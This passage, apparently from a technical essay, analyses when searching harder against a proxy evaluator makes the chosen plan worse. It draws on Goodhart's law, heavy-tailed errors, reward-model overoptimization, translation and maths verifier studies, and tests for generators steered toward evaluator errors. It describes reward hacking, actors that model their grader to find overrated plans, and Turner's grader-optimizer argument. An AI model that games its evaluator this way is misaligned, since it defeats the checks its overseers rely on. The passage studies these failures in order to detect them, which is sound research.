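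Plotting n on a logarithmic scale helps. In the standard normal example, going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds about as much value as going from ten to 1,000, so on an ordinary scale the curve looks flat while it is still rising. The designer should also mark the value of the best plan in each pool, since a curve that flattens because the planner already finds the best plan is not a problem.

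### Why the top of the ranking decides the result

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain the curve's shape with one formula. Let u be a plan's position in the ranking as a fraction, so that u = 0.99 means it outscores 99 per cent of the generator's plans. Let Q(u) be the average true value of plans at that position. The expected true value of the best-scored of n plans is then

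V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's position. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent about half the time. If true values are hard to find, the designer learns more about large searches by checking plans near the top than by checking a random sample.

V(n) can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, and it never changes direction more often than Q does. V(n) depends only on the order of the scores, so squashing them into the range 0 to 1 while preserving their order, or shrinking them all by the same proportion, does not change the curve.

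For independent normal errors with variance σ², the average true value of plans with score s rises at a rate of

(variance of V among plans with score s) / σ².

A variance is never negative, so this kind of noise cannot make the curve fall, whatever the distribution of true values.

### Goodhart's Curse and its missing conditions

Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse" predicts that the highest-ranked plans will tend to be overrated, and that this will get worse as AI systems improve, because a more powerful search can find smaller loopholes. Garrabrant's case, in which the evaluator's score and the true value are jointly normal, is an exception, and the article doesn't specify exactly when the curse applies.

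The article hints at the conditions with an example in which a designer uses smiles as a proxy for happiness. A world of truly happy people would score well because it would contain more smiles than usual. But a world full of microscopic smiling faces would score much higher while containing hardly any happiness. A designer who checked only that good plans score well would miss this problem, because the bad plans are among those that score best.

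### Heavy-tailed errors

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) try to supply the missing conditions. They model optimization as drawing a plan at random from those that score above a threshold t, then raising t. Assuming that errors are independent of true values, they find that how the plan's true value changes as t rises depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

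For example, suppose half the generator's plans are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The evaluator's errors follow one of three distributions:

- Normal, with a standard deviation of one.
- Laplace, where each further unit of error is rarer by the same factor (2.7 here).
- A power law, where every error is at least 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a plan with a particular score is one of the good ones:

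| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 94% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A plan that scores 10 is either a good plan with an error of 9 or a bad plan with an error of 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so the plan is almost certainly good. Under the power law, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer, so the score is only weak evidence of which kind of plan it is.

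With power-law errors, the winner typically scores 5 among about 60 candidates, 10 among about 600 and 100 among about 700,000. A little search helps, since a random plan is good only half the time, but a very wide search is hardly better than picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove the general version of this result for true values with an upper limit. With normal errors, the chosen plan approaches the best possible value as the search widens. With Laplace errors it levels off below that, and with heavier tails it returns to the generator's average.

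Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the theorem for heavy tails without requiring an upper limit. Let V and E be independent, and suppose that:

1. V has a finite average.
2. E is subexponential, meaning that the chance of two independent errors adding up to more than x approaches twice the chance of one error exceeding x. In other words, when the sum is huge, it is nearly always because one of the errors is huge.
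3. The tail of V is lighter than the tail of E by more than a linear factor. For some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then, as t grows,

average of V among plans with S ≥ t → average of V among all plans.

The proof covers the different ways V + E can exceed a very large t, using a margin h that grows with t, but much more slowly.

- V is below −h. The error then has to exceed t + h, and such a low V is rare to begin with.
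- V is between −h and h. The error has to be roughly t. Its tail is so flat there that the exact value of V hardly affects the chance of getting a big enough error, so the true values in this range keep their original distribution.
- V is between h and t − h. Both V and E have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one enormous error.
- V is above t − h. Such a V could reach t almost unaided, but the tail of V is so light that this is much rarer than an error of the same size.

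Nearly all plans that clear the threshold therefore have a V between −h and h. As h grows, that range covers almost the whole original distribution, so their average V returns to its starting value.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. The average V of the selected plans grows without limit if V has a finite average but no upper limit and P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors.

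The word "catastrophic" overstates the heavy-tailed result. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that the theorem only makes strong optimization as bad as no optimization, which is far from the disasters people usually have in mind. For a planner, this means that searching a million candidates produces a plan no better than generating just one.

### Errors that depend on the plan's value

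If errors are independent of the plans' true values, selection cannot make the chosen plan worse than the generator's average, however heavy the tails of the error distribution are. So if V(n) drops below V(1), the errors must depend in some way on the true values.

Thomas and Kwa expect that to be common. Ambitious plans, for instance, probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post went further and called independence implausible for most cases people worry about. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may completely misjudge one that contains clever manipulation, and such an error does not behave like random noise.

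If the evaluator's errors aren't independent of V, light tails don't guarantee that more search will keep improving the chosen plan. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the evaluator is exactly right about plans worth more than 1 or less than −1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The errors average zero at every value of V, but the highest scores come from the mediocre plans because only their scores are noisy. Kwa and colleagues say that the average value of the selected plans tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because the better plans within the noisy group still have an advantage, but they are right that a wider search eventually stops selecting exceptional plans.

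Gui and colleagues show that when errors are normal but their spread varies with true value, the chosen plan's value ends up, with enough search, at whichever value has the noisiest scores. In Arbital's example of five good actions and five bad ones, the evaluator is noisiest about the bad ones, so a wide search over many such actions would settle on a bad one. Gui and colleagues also simulated true values spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, with the most noise at the lowest values. In four of six settings, the chosen plan got clearly worse within 512 candidates. In the worst case, its value fell by 1.94 from the peak, to below the average of random picks. The evaluator had a ranking accuracy of 0.83 in one of the four settings, so good ranking accuracy does not rule out this decline.

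For plans that are simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline sets in. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

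n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ).

This only approximates the peak. If the means are 1 apart, with σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.5, n* is about 7. If σ_w is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. Two evaluators that look similar in a small test can therefore fail at very different search sizes. If correct answers instead score lower on average but vary more, accuracy can dip before it improves.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence from an earlier analysis, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which had also traced the harm to the tail of the error. They first take V and E to be jointly normal with zero means, variances a and b, and covariance c. For large t,

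average of V among plans with S > t ≈ t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If value varies more than error (a > b), the fraction is always positive, and the chosen plan's value rises without limit even though the correlation between score and value among the top scorers falls to zero. This case is called benign Goodhart. A correlation near zero among the top scorers therefore doesn't prove harm, which is a good reason to plot true value directly.

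The formula also covers cases outside Garrabrant's observation, which applies only when score and value are positively correlated. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers value by a quarter of a point. Even jointly normal errors do harm if they are large enough and tend to favour bad plans.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has heavy-tailed errors that are larger for less valuable plans. Harder selection drives true value down to zero, the lowest it can be in this example. Unexpectedly, it gets there faster when the errors have a lighter tail. The example shows that the link between error and value can matter as much as the tail, but because it is a single constructed case, it does not show that lighter tails are worse in general.

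### Searching every possible translation

Researchers have drawn this curve for several kinds of AI system. Machine translation is an unusually complete case because researchers can find the highest-scoring of all possible translations.

A neural translation model gives each next word a probability, and a translation's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Translation software normally uses beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the n best partial ones at each step, so it often misses the translation with the highest score. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exhaustively. Each added word lowers the score, so the search can safely abandon a partial translation once it scores below the best complete one found so far.

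They tried this by translating 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU is a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the top score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exhaustive search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The empty translation scored highest for more than half the sentences. In three other models that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, it scored highest for between 26 and 48 per cent of sentences. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, plots quality against search size and shows that quality peaks at n = 10, after which the outputs become too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also notes that the failures of ordinary search had been hiding large flaws in the models.

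The problem comes from a bias towards short outputs. If a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7 at each word, its overall probability is about 0.0008, which is lower than that of an empty translation with a probability of 0.001. For almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words), the most probable translation was empty.

Adjusting the score helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the source, many of the new highest-scoring translations were 30 to 50 per cent as long. Dividing the score by the translation's length fixed the lengths, but on the sentences they could test, exhaustive search still reached only 36.4 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

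Beam search uses the scores to decide which partial translations to extend, so its candidates depend more on the evaluator than sampled ones do. But exhaustive search finds the same highest-scoring translation whatever order it searches in. The empty translations it selects therefore come from the evaluator's errors and the decision to take the highest score, not from how candidates reached the evaluator.

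### Sampling more answers to maths problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues tested best-of-n with a separate generator and evaluator in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a language model, the generator, on 7,500 school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained another model, the verifier, to predict these marks. On new problems, the generator produced many solutions and the verifier picked one.

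With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. But the generator did not change during the test and had no access to the verifier's scores, so more search only gave it more chances to make a mistake that the verifier would rate highly.

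Cobbe and colleagues also let the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. This fits the idea that the highest-ranked solutions in a large pool are less trustworthy than those just below them, though voting can also help by averaging out ordinary mistakes.

### A formula for the rise and fall

The following year, Gao and colleagues measured the curve with language models that answer general requests. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores from a large reward model (an evaluator trained on human preferences) as the true value, or "gold" scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller evaluators, the proxies, on most of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

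To measure how much optimization best-of-n applies, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of winners has moved from the generator's normal output. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of KL, the average gold score relative to the unselected answers followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. For example, a proxy whose peak is at d = 2 works best with about 150 candidates, and it takes about 24 million to cancel out the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

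Gao et al. use Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret the two coefficients. They attribute part of the initial shortfall, which affects α, to regressional Goodhart. Independent normal noise cannot explain the later fall, and they think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, because strong selection favours answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they considered the models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the formula might fail for models that could.

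The mapping is an interpretation that the experiment does not test separately, but the set-up narrows down the possible causes. The gold model labelled the comparisons without random mistakes, and the proxies' own errors were repeatable. Re-scoring with the same proxy would therefore have missed a problem that was clear from the search-size curve.

Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. The clearest evidence against them was that one model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. If the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies were also light-tailed and independent of value, the gold scores in that study should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think error and value were most likely related, but they acknowledge that the proxies may have had heavier tails than the models they examined.

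### Measurements from 2026

In more recent measurements, the decline is far from universal. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in two maths collections, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and had four reward models score them. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the curves showed a statistically clear decline.

One curve fell clearly when the evaluators saw only the answers. On MATH-500, the Tulu reward model's accuracy peaked at four candidates and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256 (95 per cent interval 3 to 9 points). The top 1 per cent of its ranking went from better than average to worse than average, as the formula for V(n) requires. The clear fall disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept a place for the question in the input but masked its content, so missing information does not fully explain it. The unfamiliar input format may have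 contributed.

They also examined public data covering five tasks, with four generators and 32 answers to each prompt. Across 65 combinations of task and evaluator, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation.

These results are reassuring only for searches of the sizes tested. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one plan in 10,000. A search over 100 candidates has a 1 per cent chance of including such a plan, so the curve will probably show no problem, but at 10,000 candidates the chance is 63 per cent. Gui and colleagues prove that no test on a finite pool can guarantee that the curve keeps rising for larger pools. A test with 256 candidates would not have shown the decline that Cobbe and colleagues found, which began after 400.

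*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) went much further, with 8,192 answers per prompt. It varied the number of comparisons M used to train the evaluator from 600 to 300,000, and found that the highest average gold score reached by best-of-n fits a + b√(log M). Over that 500-fold range, the square-root term increases by only 40 per cent. Better evaluators make more search worthwhile, but with strongly diminishing returns.

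*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives a bound that helps explain why a moderate search can be best. One term covers the loss from having too few good candidates. The other covers reward hacking, and it grows with the search because a larger search is more likely to select an answer on which the evaluator and the true reward disagree.

### Adversarial-looking winners without an adversary

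A strange winning output with an extremely high score is weak evidence that anything has steered the generator. In the translation experiment, empty outputs got the best possible score, and in the other experiment, a verifier rated wrong solutions above hundreds of others. Both results look like exploits, but ranking alone selected them.

A reader of the Arbital article compared picking the best of n to constructing adversarial inputs. People usually construct such inputs by following the evaluator's gradient, which shows what small changes would raise the score. Picking the best of n is a cruder way to do this, like a single generation of evolution, with random variation followed by selection.

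Blind selection can only choose among the plans its generator produces. If one plan in a thousand exploits a flaw, a planner will find one in about a thousand tries, but if the chance is one in a trillion, it will probably never find one. A guided search can find much rarer outputs. Kwa and colleagues used gradient-guided search to look for texts that one of their reward models would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for texts from an ordinary chat model. The chat model would need about 10⁵⁸² attempts to produce that exact text by chance.

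## Checking whether the generator is steered towards evaluator errors

Many planners use the evaluator while generating candidates, so its scores affect which plans enter the pool as well as which one is chosen. The designer needs to know whether this is filling the pool with plans that the evaluator overrates.

### What the generator gets from the evaluator

Generators differ in how much information about the evaluator they use:

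- A blind sampler uses none. Best-of-n is a blind sampler followed by a ranking step.
- A score follower changes a plan, checks whether the score went up, and builds on the changes that helped. It may calculate the evaluator's gradient, or it may mutate plans at random and keep the best, as evolutionary search does.
- A trained generator has learned from the scores of past plans. Its first proposal for a new task already has features that used to score well.
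- An evaluator modeller has some representation of the evaluator, such as its source code, and works out which plans it would overrate. Contractor C, who guessed that the timber quantity was wrong and priced his bid around it, belongs here.

Real systems mix these. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists some methods that automated AI research systems use. One method copies high-scoring solutions between separate populations, which is score following. Another puts the best past solutions and their scores into a language model's prompt before it writes the next solution. The model may just imitate them, but it could also infer what the evaluator rewards. A higher score can come from better search or from a flaw in the evaluator, and a leaderboard does not show which.

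A generator can exploit an evaluator's flaw without representing it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that favouring high-scoring outputs is enough to make a scoring mistake more common. In one production system, a prompt change raised the share of the system's reasoning that an automated judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

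### Plans on a sphere

A geometric example shows how much difference direction makes. Suppose 10,000 numbers describe each plan, and their squares must add up to 10,000. The plans then lie on a sphere of radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions. The plan's true value is its first number, x₁, and the evaluator's error is its second, x₂, so the score is x₁ + x₂. (Any two perpendicular linear functions with a slope of one would give the same results.)

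Each number in a random plan is nearly standard normal, because the squares average one. Blind sampling therefore gives the same result as the earlier standard normal example, in which the highest-scoring of a million plans has a value of about 3.4 and an error of about 3.4.

A score follower can do far better. It raises x₁ and x₂ together and shrinks all the other numbers to zero, until

x₁ = x₂ = 100/√2 = 70.7.

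The plan now scores 141.4. A blind sampler would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ draws to expect even half that score.

A generator that maximizes the error alone reaches x₂ = 100 and x₁ = 0. It needs more information than a score follower, because x₁ and x₂ have the same effect on the score, and telling them apart requires knowing what the designer really values. Its plan also scores lower, 100 instead of 141.4, because ignoring real value lowers the score when there is some to be gained. The ranking step would therefore choose the score follower's plan.

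Now suppose no plan can be worth more than 5, however large x₁ is. The score follower raises x₁ to 5 and uses the rest of the radius to increase the error to √(10,000 − 25) ≈ 99.9.

| Generator | Value, no cap | Error, no cap | Value, capped at 5 | Error, capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, best of a million | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Score follower | 70.7 | 70.7 | 5 | 99.9 |
| Error maximizer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

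With the cap in place, the evaluator overrates the score follower's plan almost as much as the error maximizer's, even though the score follower doesn't aim for error. Directed search alone can therefore produce extreme errors. Whether these errors dominate depends on how much the true value can increase.

The cap hardly affects the blind sampler because few of its plans are good enough to reach it. If a designer plotted true value against search size up to a million candidates, the curve would still be rising, but it would not show what happens when a score follower replaces the blind sampler.

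*On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (2017), the comment that likened best-of-n to evolutionary search for adversarial inputs, covers both directed search and limited value. Sören Mindermann posted it on Arbital's article under the name Sören Mind. He suggests that Goodhart's curse will usually apply wherever adversarial inputs exist, and that one requirement is a high-dimensional space of inputs. He thinks Garrabrant's joint normal example is harmless because it has no such space to exploit. He adds that selection can go wrong even without a high-dimensional space if the feature the designer cares about has an upper limit and the noise does not, since the most promising candidates are then the ones with the most noise.

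The sphere supports the second condition more than the first. With 10,000 dimensions, the score can go very high, but without the cap, half of that score is real value.

### Random noise against worst-case noise

On the sphere, a typical random plan has an error of about 1, positive or negative, while the largest possible error is 100. The ratio between them is the square root of the number of dimensions. The same square-root ratio appears in research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cauliflower" to a picture.

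Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found that changing a picture's label takes a change about √d times as large in a random direction as in the worst direction, where d is the number of numbers that make up the picture. Near a flat boundary between two labels, only the part of the change perpendicular to the boundary matters. A random change of length one has d components whose squares add up to one, so that part is typically about 1/√d. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had found this factor for linear classifiers. The 2016 paper extended it to boundaries with a small enough curvature, and Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended it to further kinds of random noise.

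The 2016 paper also covers an intermediate case, in which an attacker can search for the worst change, but only within m directions picked at random. The change then has to be √(d/m) times as large as the worst case. An attacker who controls one per cent of the directions needs a change only 10 times as large, however many dimensions there are.

To check this, Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio in four combinations of neural network and image collection, averaging across 1,000 images for each. The ratio stayed within about 10 per cent of √(d/m), even when m was a hundredth of d. In one demonstration, random noise had to be clearly visible before a network classified a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke. The noise needed was much harder to see when it was found by searching within ten random directions.

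A little steering can therefore raise a plan's score more than a lot of blind search. If a score follower on the uncapped sphere can use only 100 randomly chosen directions out of 10,000, it still gets about 7.1 of value and 7.1 of error, twice as much of each as the best of a million random plans.

A slight change to a photograph of a cauliflower cannot make it a photograph of an artichoke, so all the resulting movement in the classifier's output is error. The capped sphere is similar. The comparison with a planner is limited because a planner's changes may improve the plan. The √d factor describes only how far steering can move the score, not how much of that movement is error.

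Steering does not have to produce an unusual plan. *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025) used gradient-free evolutionary search to look for images that object-recognition networks get wrong, and found many within the training distribution. A check that rejects only unfamiliar plans would miss errors of this kind.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common proposal

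Suppose a blind sampler proposes a plan that the evaluator greatly overrates once in a million draws on average. It has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that plan within 1,000 draws and a 63 per cent chance within a million draws. A trained generator that proposes the plan 1 per cent of the time will almost certainly produce it within 1,000 draws.

A few rounds of training can take a plan that fools the evaluator from one in a million proposals to about one in a hundred. Suppose each round draws plans in groups of ten, keeps the highest-scoring plan from each group, and trains the generator to imitate these winners exactly. If the fooling plan always scores highest, each round at first makes it nearly ten times as common, and it accounts for almost 1 per cent of proposals after four rounds and 63 per cent after six. Six rounds of picking the best of ten are equivalent to picking the best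 of a million, so a single proposal from the trained generator reflects as much selection as a million-plan search. A designer who sees the planner compare only ten candidates could badly underestimate how much selection has taken place.

Training can amplify only plans that the generator samples. If the first round draws 10,000 plans, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is the plan that fools the evaluator. But if partial versions of that plan also score well, the generator can learn those first and reach the full version in steps.

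A score follower finds the plan faster than a blind sampler only if getting part of the plan right raises the score. Suppose the evaluator makes its mistake only when 20 yes-or-no features have one particular setting. There are about a million combinations, so a blind sampler finds the right one about once in a million draws. If every correct feature raises the score a little, a score follower can test the features one at a time and needs about 20 trials. If the score changes only when all 20 are right, the score follower does no better than the blind sampler. An evaluator modeller that can read the evaluator's source code could write the plan at the first attempt in both cases.

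This gives the designer some evidence about which kind of generator the planner uses. If the planner produces an elaborate exploit after a handful of attempts, and simpler versions would have gained nothing, neither blind sampling nor score following explains it well. The generator either learned the exploit in earlier training or inferred it from information about the evaluator.

Wahi gives an exact example of how selection and training treat the same flaw. There are five possible outputs:

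| Output | How often the generator produces it | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A random output is worth 0.31 on average. With best-of-n, the average rises to 0.68 at eight candidates and then falls towards 0.10 as output e is chosen increasingly often. As a simple stand-in for training, Wahi multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. As λ grows from zero, the average value rises to about 0.67 and then declines. At λ = 20 it is 0.40, and output e's share of proposals has risen from 0.5 to 33 per cent. The calculation only favours high scores and doesn't represent the evaluator's mistake about e.

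### Comparing true values at the same score

Besides re-scoring plans and widening the search, the designer can run a third test, which keeps the evaluator fixed and swaps the generator:

1. For each task, draw a pool of plans from a blind sampler and score them.
2. Score the suspect generator's plans for the same tasks with the same evaluator.
3. Match plans from the two generators that have the same score.
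4. Measure their true values by some independent means, and compare the averages.

The matching works because winning adds no information about a plan's value once all the scores are known. If a blind sampler draws n plans for a task independently from the same distribution, the losing plans' scores add none either. For a winner that scores s, therefore,

E[V | S = s, and the plan won out of n] = E[V | S = s].

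The number of candidates does not appear on the right-hand side. A wider search makes high scores more common, but it does not change what a plan with a given score is worth, even if the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on the plan's value. So if the suspect generator's plans are worth less than blindly drawn plans with the same score, the amount of search cannot explain the shortfall, which points to steering.

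*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives the result for normal distributions and a formula for cases where it fails. The test for steering is inferred from this result and is not an established method.

A single blind pool is enough to compute the whole baseline. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which calls the score minus the true value "rent", draws 256 answers to each prompt and computes the expected score, true value and rent of the best of n using the same weights that give the search-size curve. With enough plans, matching individual scores is better than matching averages, because two groups with the same average score can have very different numbers of extreme plans.

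On the sphere, a blindly drawn plan that scores 6 has an average true value of 3. If an error maximizer stops when its plan scores 6, that plan has a true value of 0, so the shortfall is 3. The true values of blindly drawn plans with the same score have a standard deviation of 0.71. With 25 plans from each generator and a similar spread in both groups, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.2, so a shortfall of 3 would be obvious.

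A generator can pass this check without producing good plans, because a pass only means that it gets no more error per point of score than blind search would. A score follower that starts from a random plan and stops at a score of 6 shows no shortfall, because it has added equal amounts of value and error. Training that imitates the winners of blind comparisons also passes, since it amounts to a wider search. In Wahi's example, the generator at λ = 20 and best-of-n with 51 candidates both have an average score of 0.923. Their average true values are 0.398 and 0.395, well below the peak of 0.68.

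The test also works only at scores that both generators reach. On the capped sphere, the harm from the score follower occurs at scores above 10, where all further gains are error, but a blind sampler would need about a trillion draws to produce a plan that scores 10. With no blind baseline in that range, the designer has to check directly whether true value still rises with the score follower's score.

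### The nearest experiment

Gao and colleagues ran something close to a generator swap. They optimized against the same type of proxy evaluator using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL), which repeatedly adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher.

At first, RL had a lower gold score (the stand-in for true value) than best-of-n at the same proxy score, which is the kind of shortfall the test is meant to detect. But RL later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. If training had been steering the generator towards the proxy's errors, the gap should have widened as training continued, so the early shortfall is weak evidence of steering. The comparison also used average scores, not individually matched plans.

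They also compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold scores peaked after about the same amount of optimization. They had thought a larger model might overoptimize sooner. The result provides little evidence about how a generator that models its evaluator would behave, since these GPT-3 models were probably too weak to do that.

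The experiment also gives a reason to match plans by score rather than by how far the generator has moved from its starting point. RL had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score. Some changes to a generator affect neither its scores nor the value of its plans, while a small, targeted change can greatly affect both. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the evaluator scores at 1. A generator that moves far from this starting point (a KL divergence of 0.280) but makes the overrated output less likely has an average error of 0.15. One that moves only slightly (0.013) but makes that output more likely has an average error of 0.40.

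### Shortfalls with other causes

The suspect generator may simply be worse at making plans. In the standard normal example, the average plan is worth 0 and a plan that scores 6 is worth 3. If the suspect generator's plans are worth −1 on average, with the same spread and the same noise, its plans that score 6 are worth

−1 + ½ × (6 + 1) = 2.5.

That is a shortfall of 0.5 without any steering. The designer can check for steering by taking a random sample of the generator's proposals before the ranking step and measuring both their true values and their errors. A poor generator has a low average value and an average error near zero. If the average error is clearly positive, and the blind sampler's is not, the proposals were already overrated before the ranking step. The optimizer's curse affects only plans that a comparison has picked out, so the ranking step cannot have caused this overrating.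 But a score follower also compares plans while it works, so some of the error in its proposals may be the optimizer's curse from those comparisons.

Pooling results from different tasks can also mislead. Suppose some tasks are easy, so that all the plans for them are good, and others are hard. Lu and Deng work through a case with ten candidates in which half the variance in true value is common to all ten and the errors are independent. If a plan chosen in advance scores 3.25, its expected true value is 0.65. If a plan scores 3.25 and is also the best of the ten, its expected true value is only 0.40, because the lower scores of the other nine suggest that the task is hard. The discrepancy grows with the number of candidates. If the errors have more in common than the values do, the best-scoring plan has the higher expected value instead, which could hide real steering. Matching plans within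 each task avoids the problem, provided the draws within a task are independent.

Near-duplicate plans break that independence. A score follower may submit 50 slight variations of one plan, all worth about the same, with a fresh error in each score. The top-scoring variation is then usually the one with the error that raised its score the most. A company has the same problem when it tests one change many times and keeps only the successes, and *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a similar case. The designer should count the 50 variations as one plan, or score the winner again.

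Planners that use the evaluator at every step can also throw away good plans before finishing them. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared blind sampling with a beam search in which a verifier decided which partial solutions to continue. They measured the share of maths problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. In one comparison, guided search was more than 20 percentage points ahead with a single finished solution, but about 5 points behind with 32. On a harder set of problems, the deficit was nearly 30 points. They traced between 77 and 89 per cent of the failures of one type of guided search to the verifier discarding every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

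Independent normal noise can cause this without any steering towards a flaw, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) show in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. At each step, a hopeless partial solution may happen to outscore all the workable ones. If the search keeps only one partial solution and has a 5 per cent chance of this mistake at each step, it avoids the mistake for 20 steps only 36 per cent of the time. Keeping several partial solutions helps, because several errors then have to coincide. The search method can also be at fault. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which beam search does substantially worse than a method that samples, even though the scores of partial answers contain no estimation errors.

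Finally, the suspect generator may produce plans of a kind that the evaluator has rarely encountered, and the evaluator could overrate them even if the generator never had access to its scores. To control for this, and for the effect of step-by-step search, the designer can build a second copy of the generator that uses a different evaluator, B, and score the plans from both copies with the original evaluator, A. If both copies show a shortfall against the blind sampler, the likely cause is unfamiliar plans or the search method. If only the copy that used A's scores shows a shortfall, steering towards A's errors is the better explanation. This control works only if A and B have different weaknesses. If they learned from the same data, A may also overrate a plan that exploits B, and the designer would wrongly conclude that nothing had steered the generator.

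## Does a planner that ranks its own plans attack its own evaluator?

A designer can replace the generator or the evaluator only if they are separate parts. When a person plans, the same mind comes up with options, judges them and chooses one, and an advanced AI system might work the same way. In three essays from 2022, Alex Turner argued that some planners of this kind search for mistakes in their own evaluators whenever they plan, and that AI developers should stop designing them. Other alignment researchers replied at length, disagreeing mostly about whether the problem comes from the ranking step, the generator, or the training that produced them both.

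### When high grades are the goal

Turner was criticizing a common type of proposal for making advanced AI safe. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how good each plan is. The developers try to make the grader accurate and to train the actor to propose plans that the grader rates highly. Turner's example goal is making diamonds.

Turner objects that an actor that aims only at high grades has no reason to prefer a plan that makes diamonds to one that makes the grader overestimate the number of diamonds. If the overrated plan can score higher, the actor will look for it, and it can do so without tampering with any equipment. Turner calls such an actor a grader-optimizer. For example, if the grade were how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would look for a plan that would fool Einstein.

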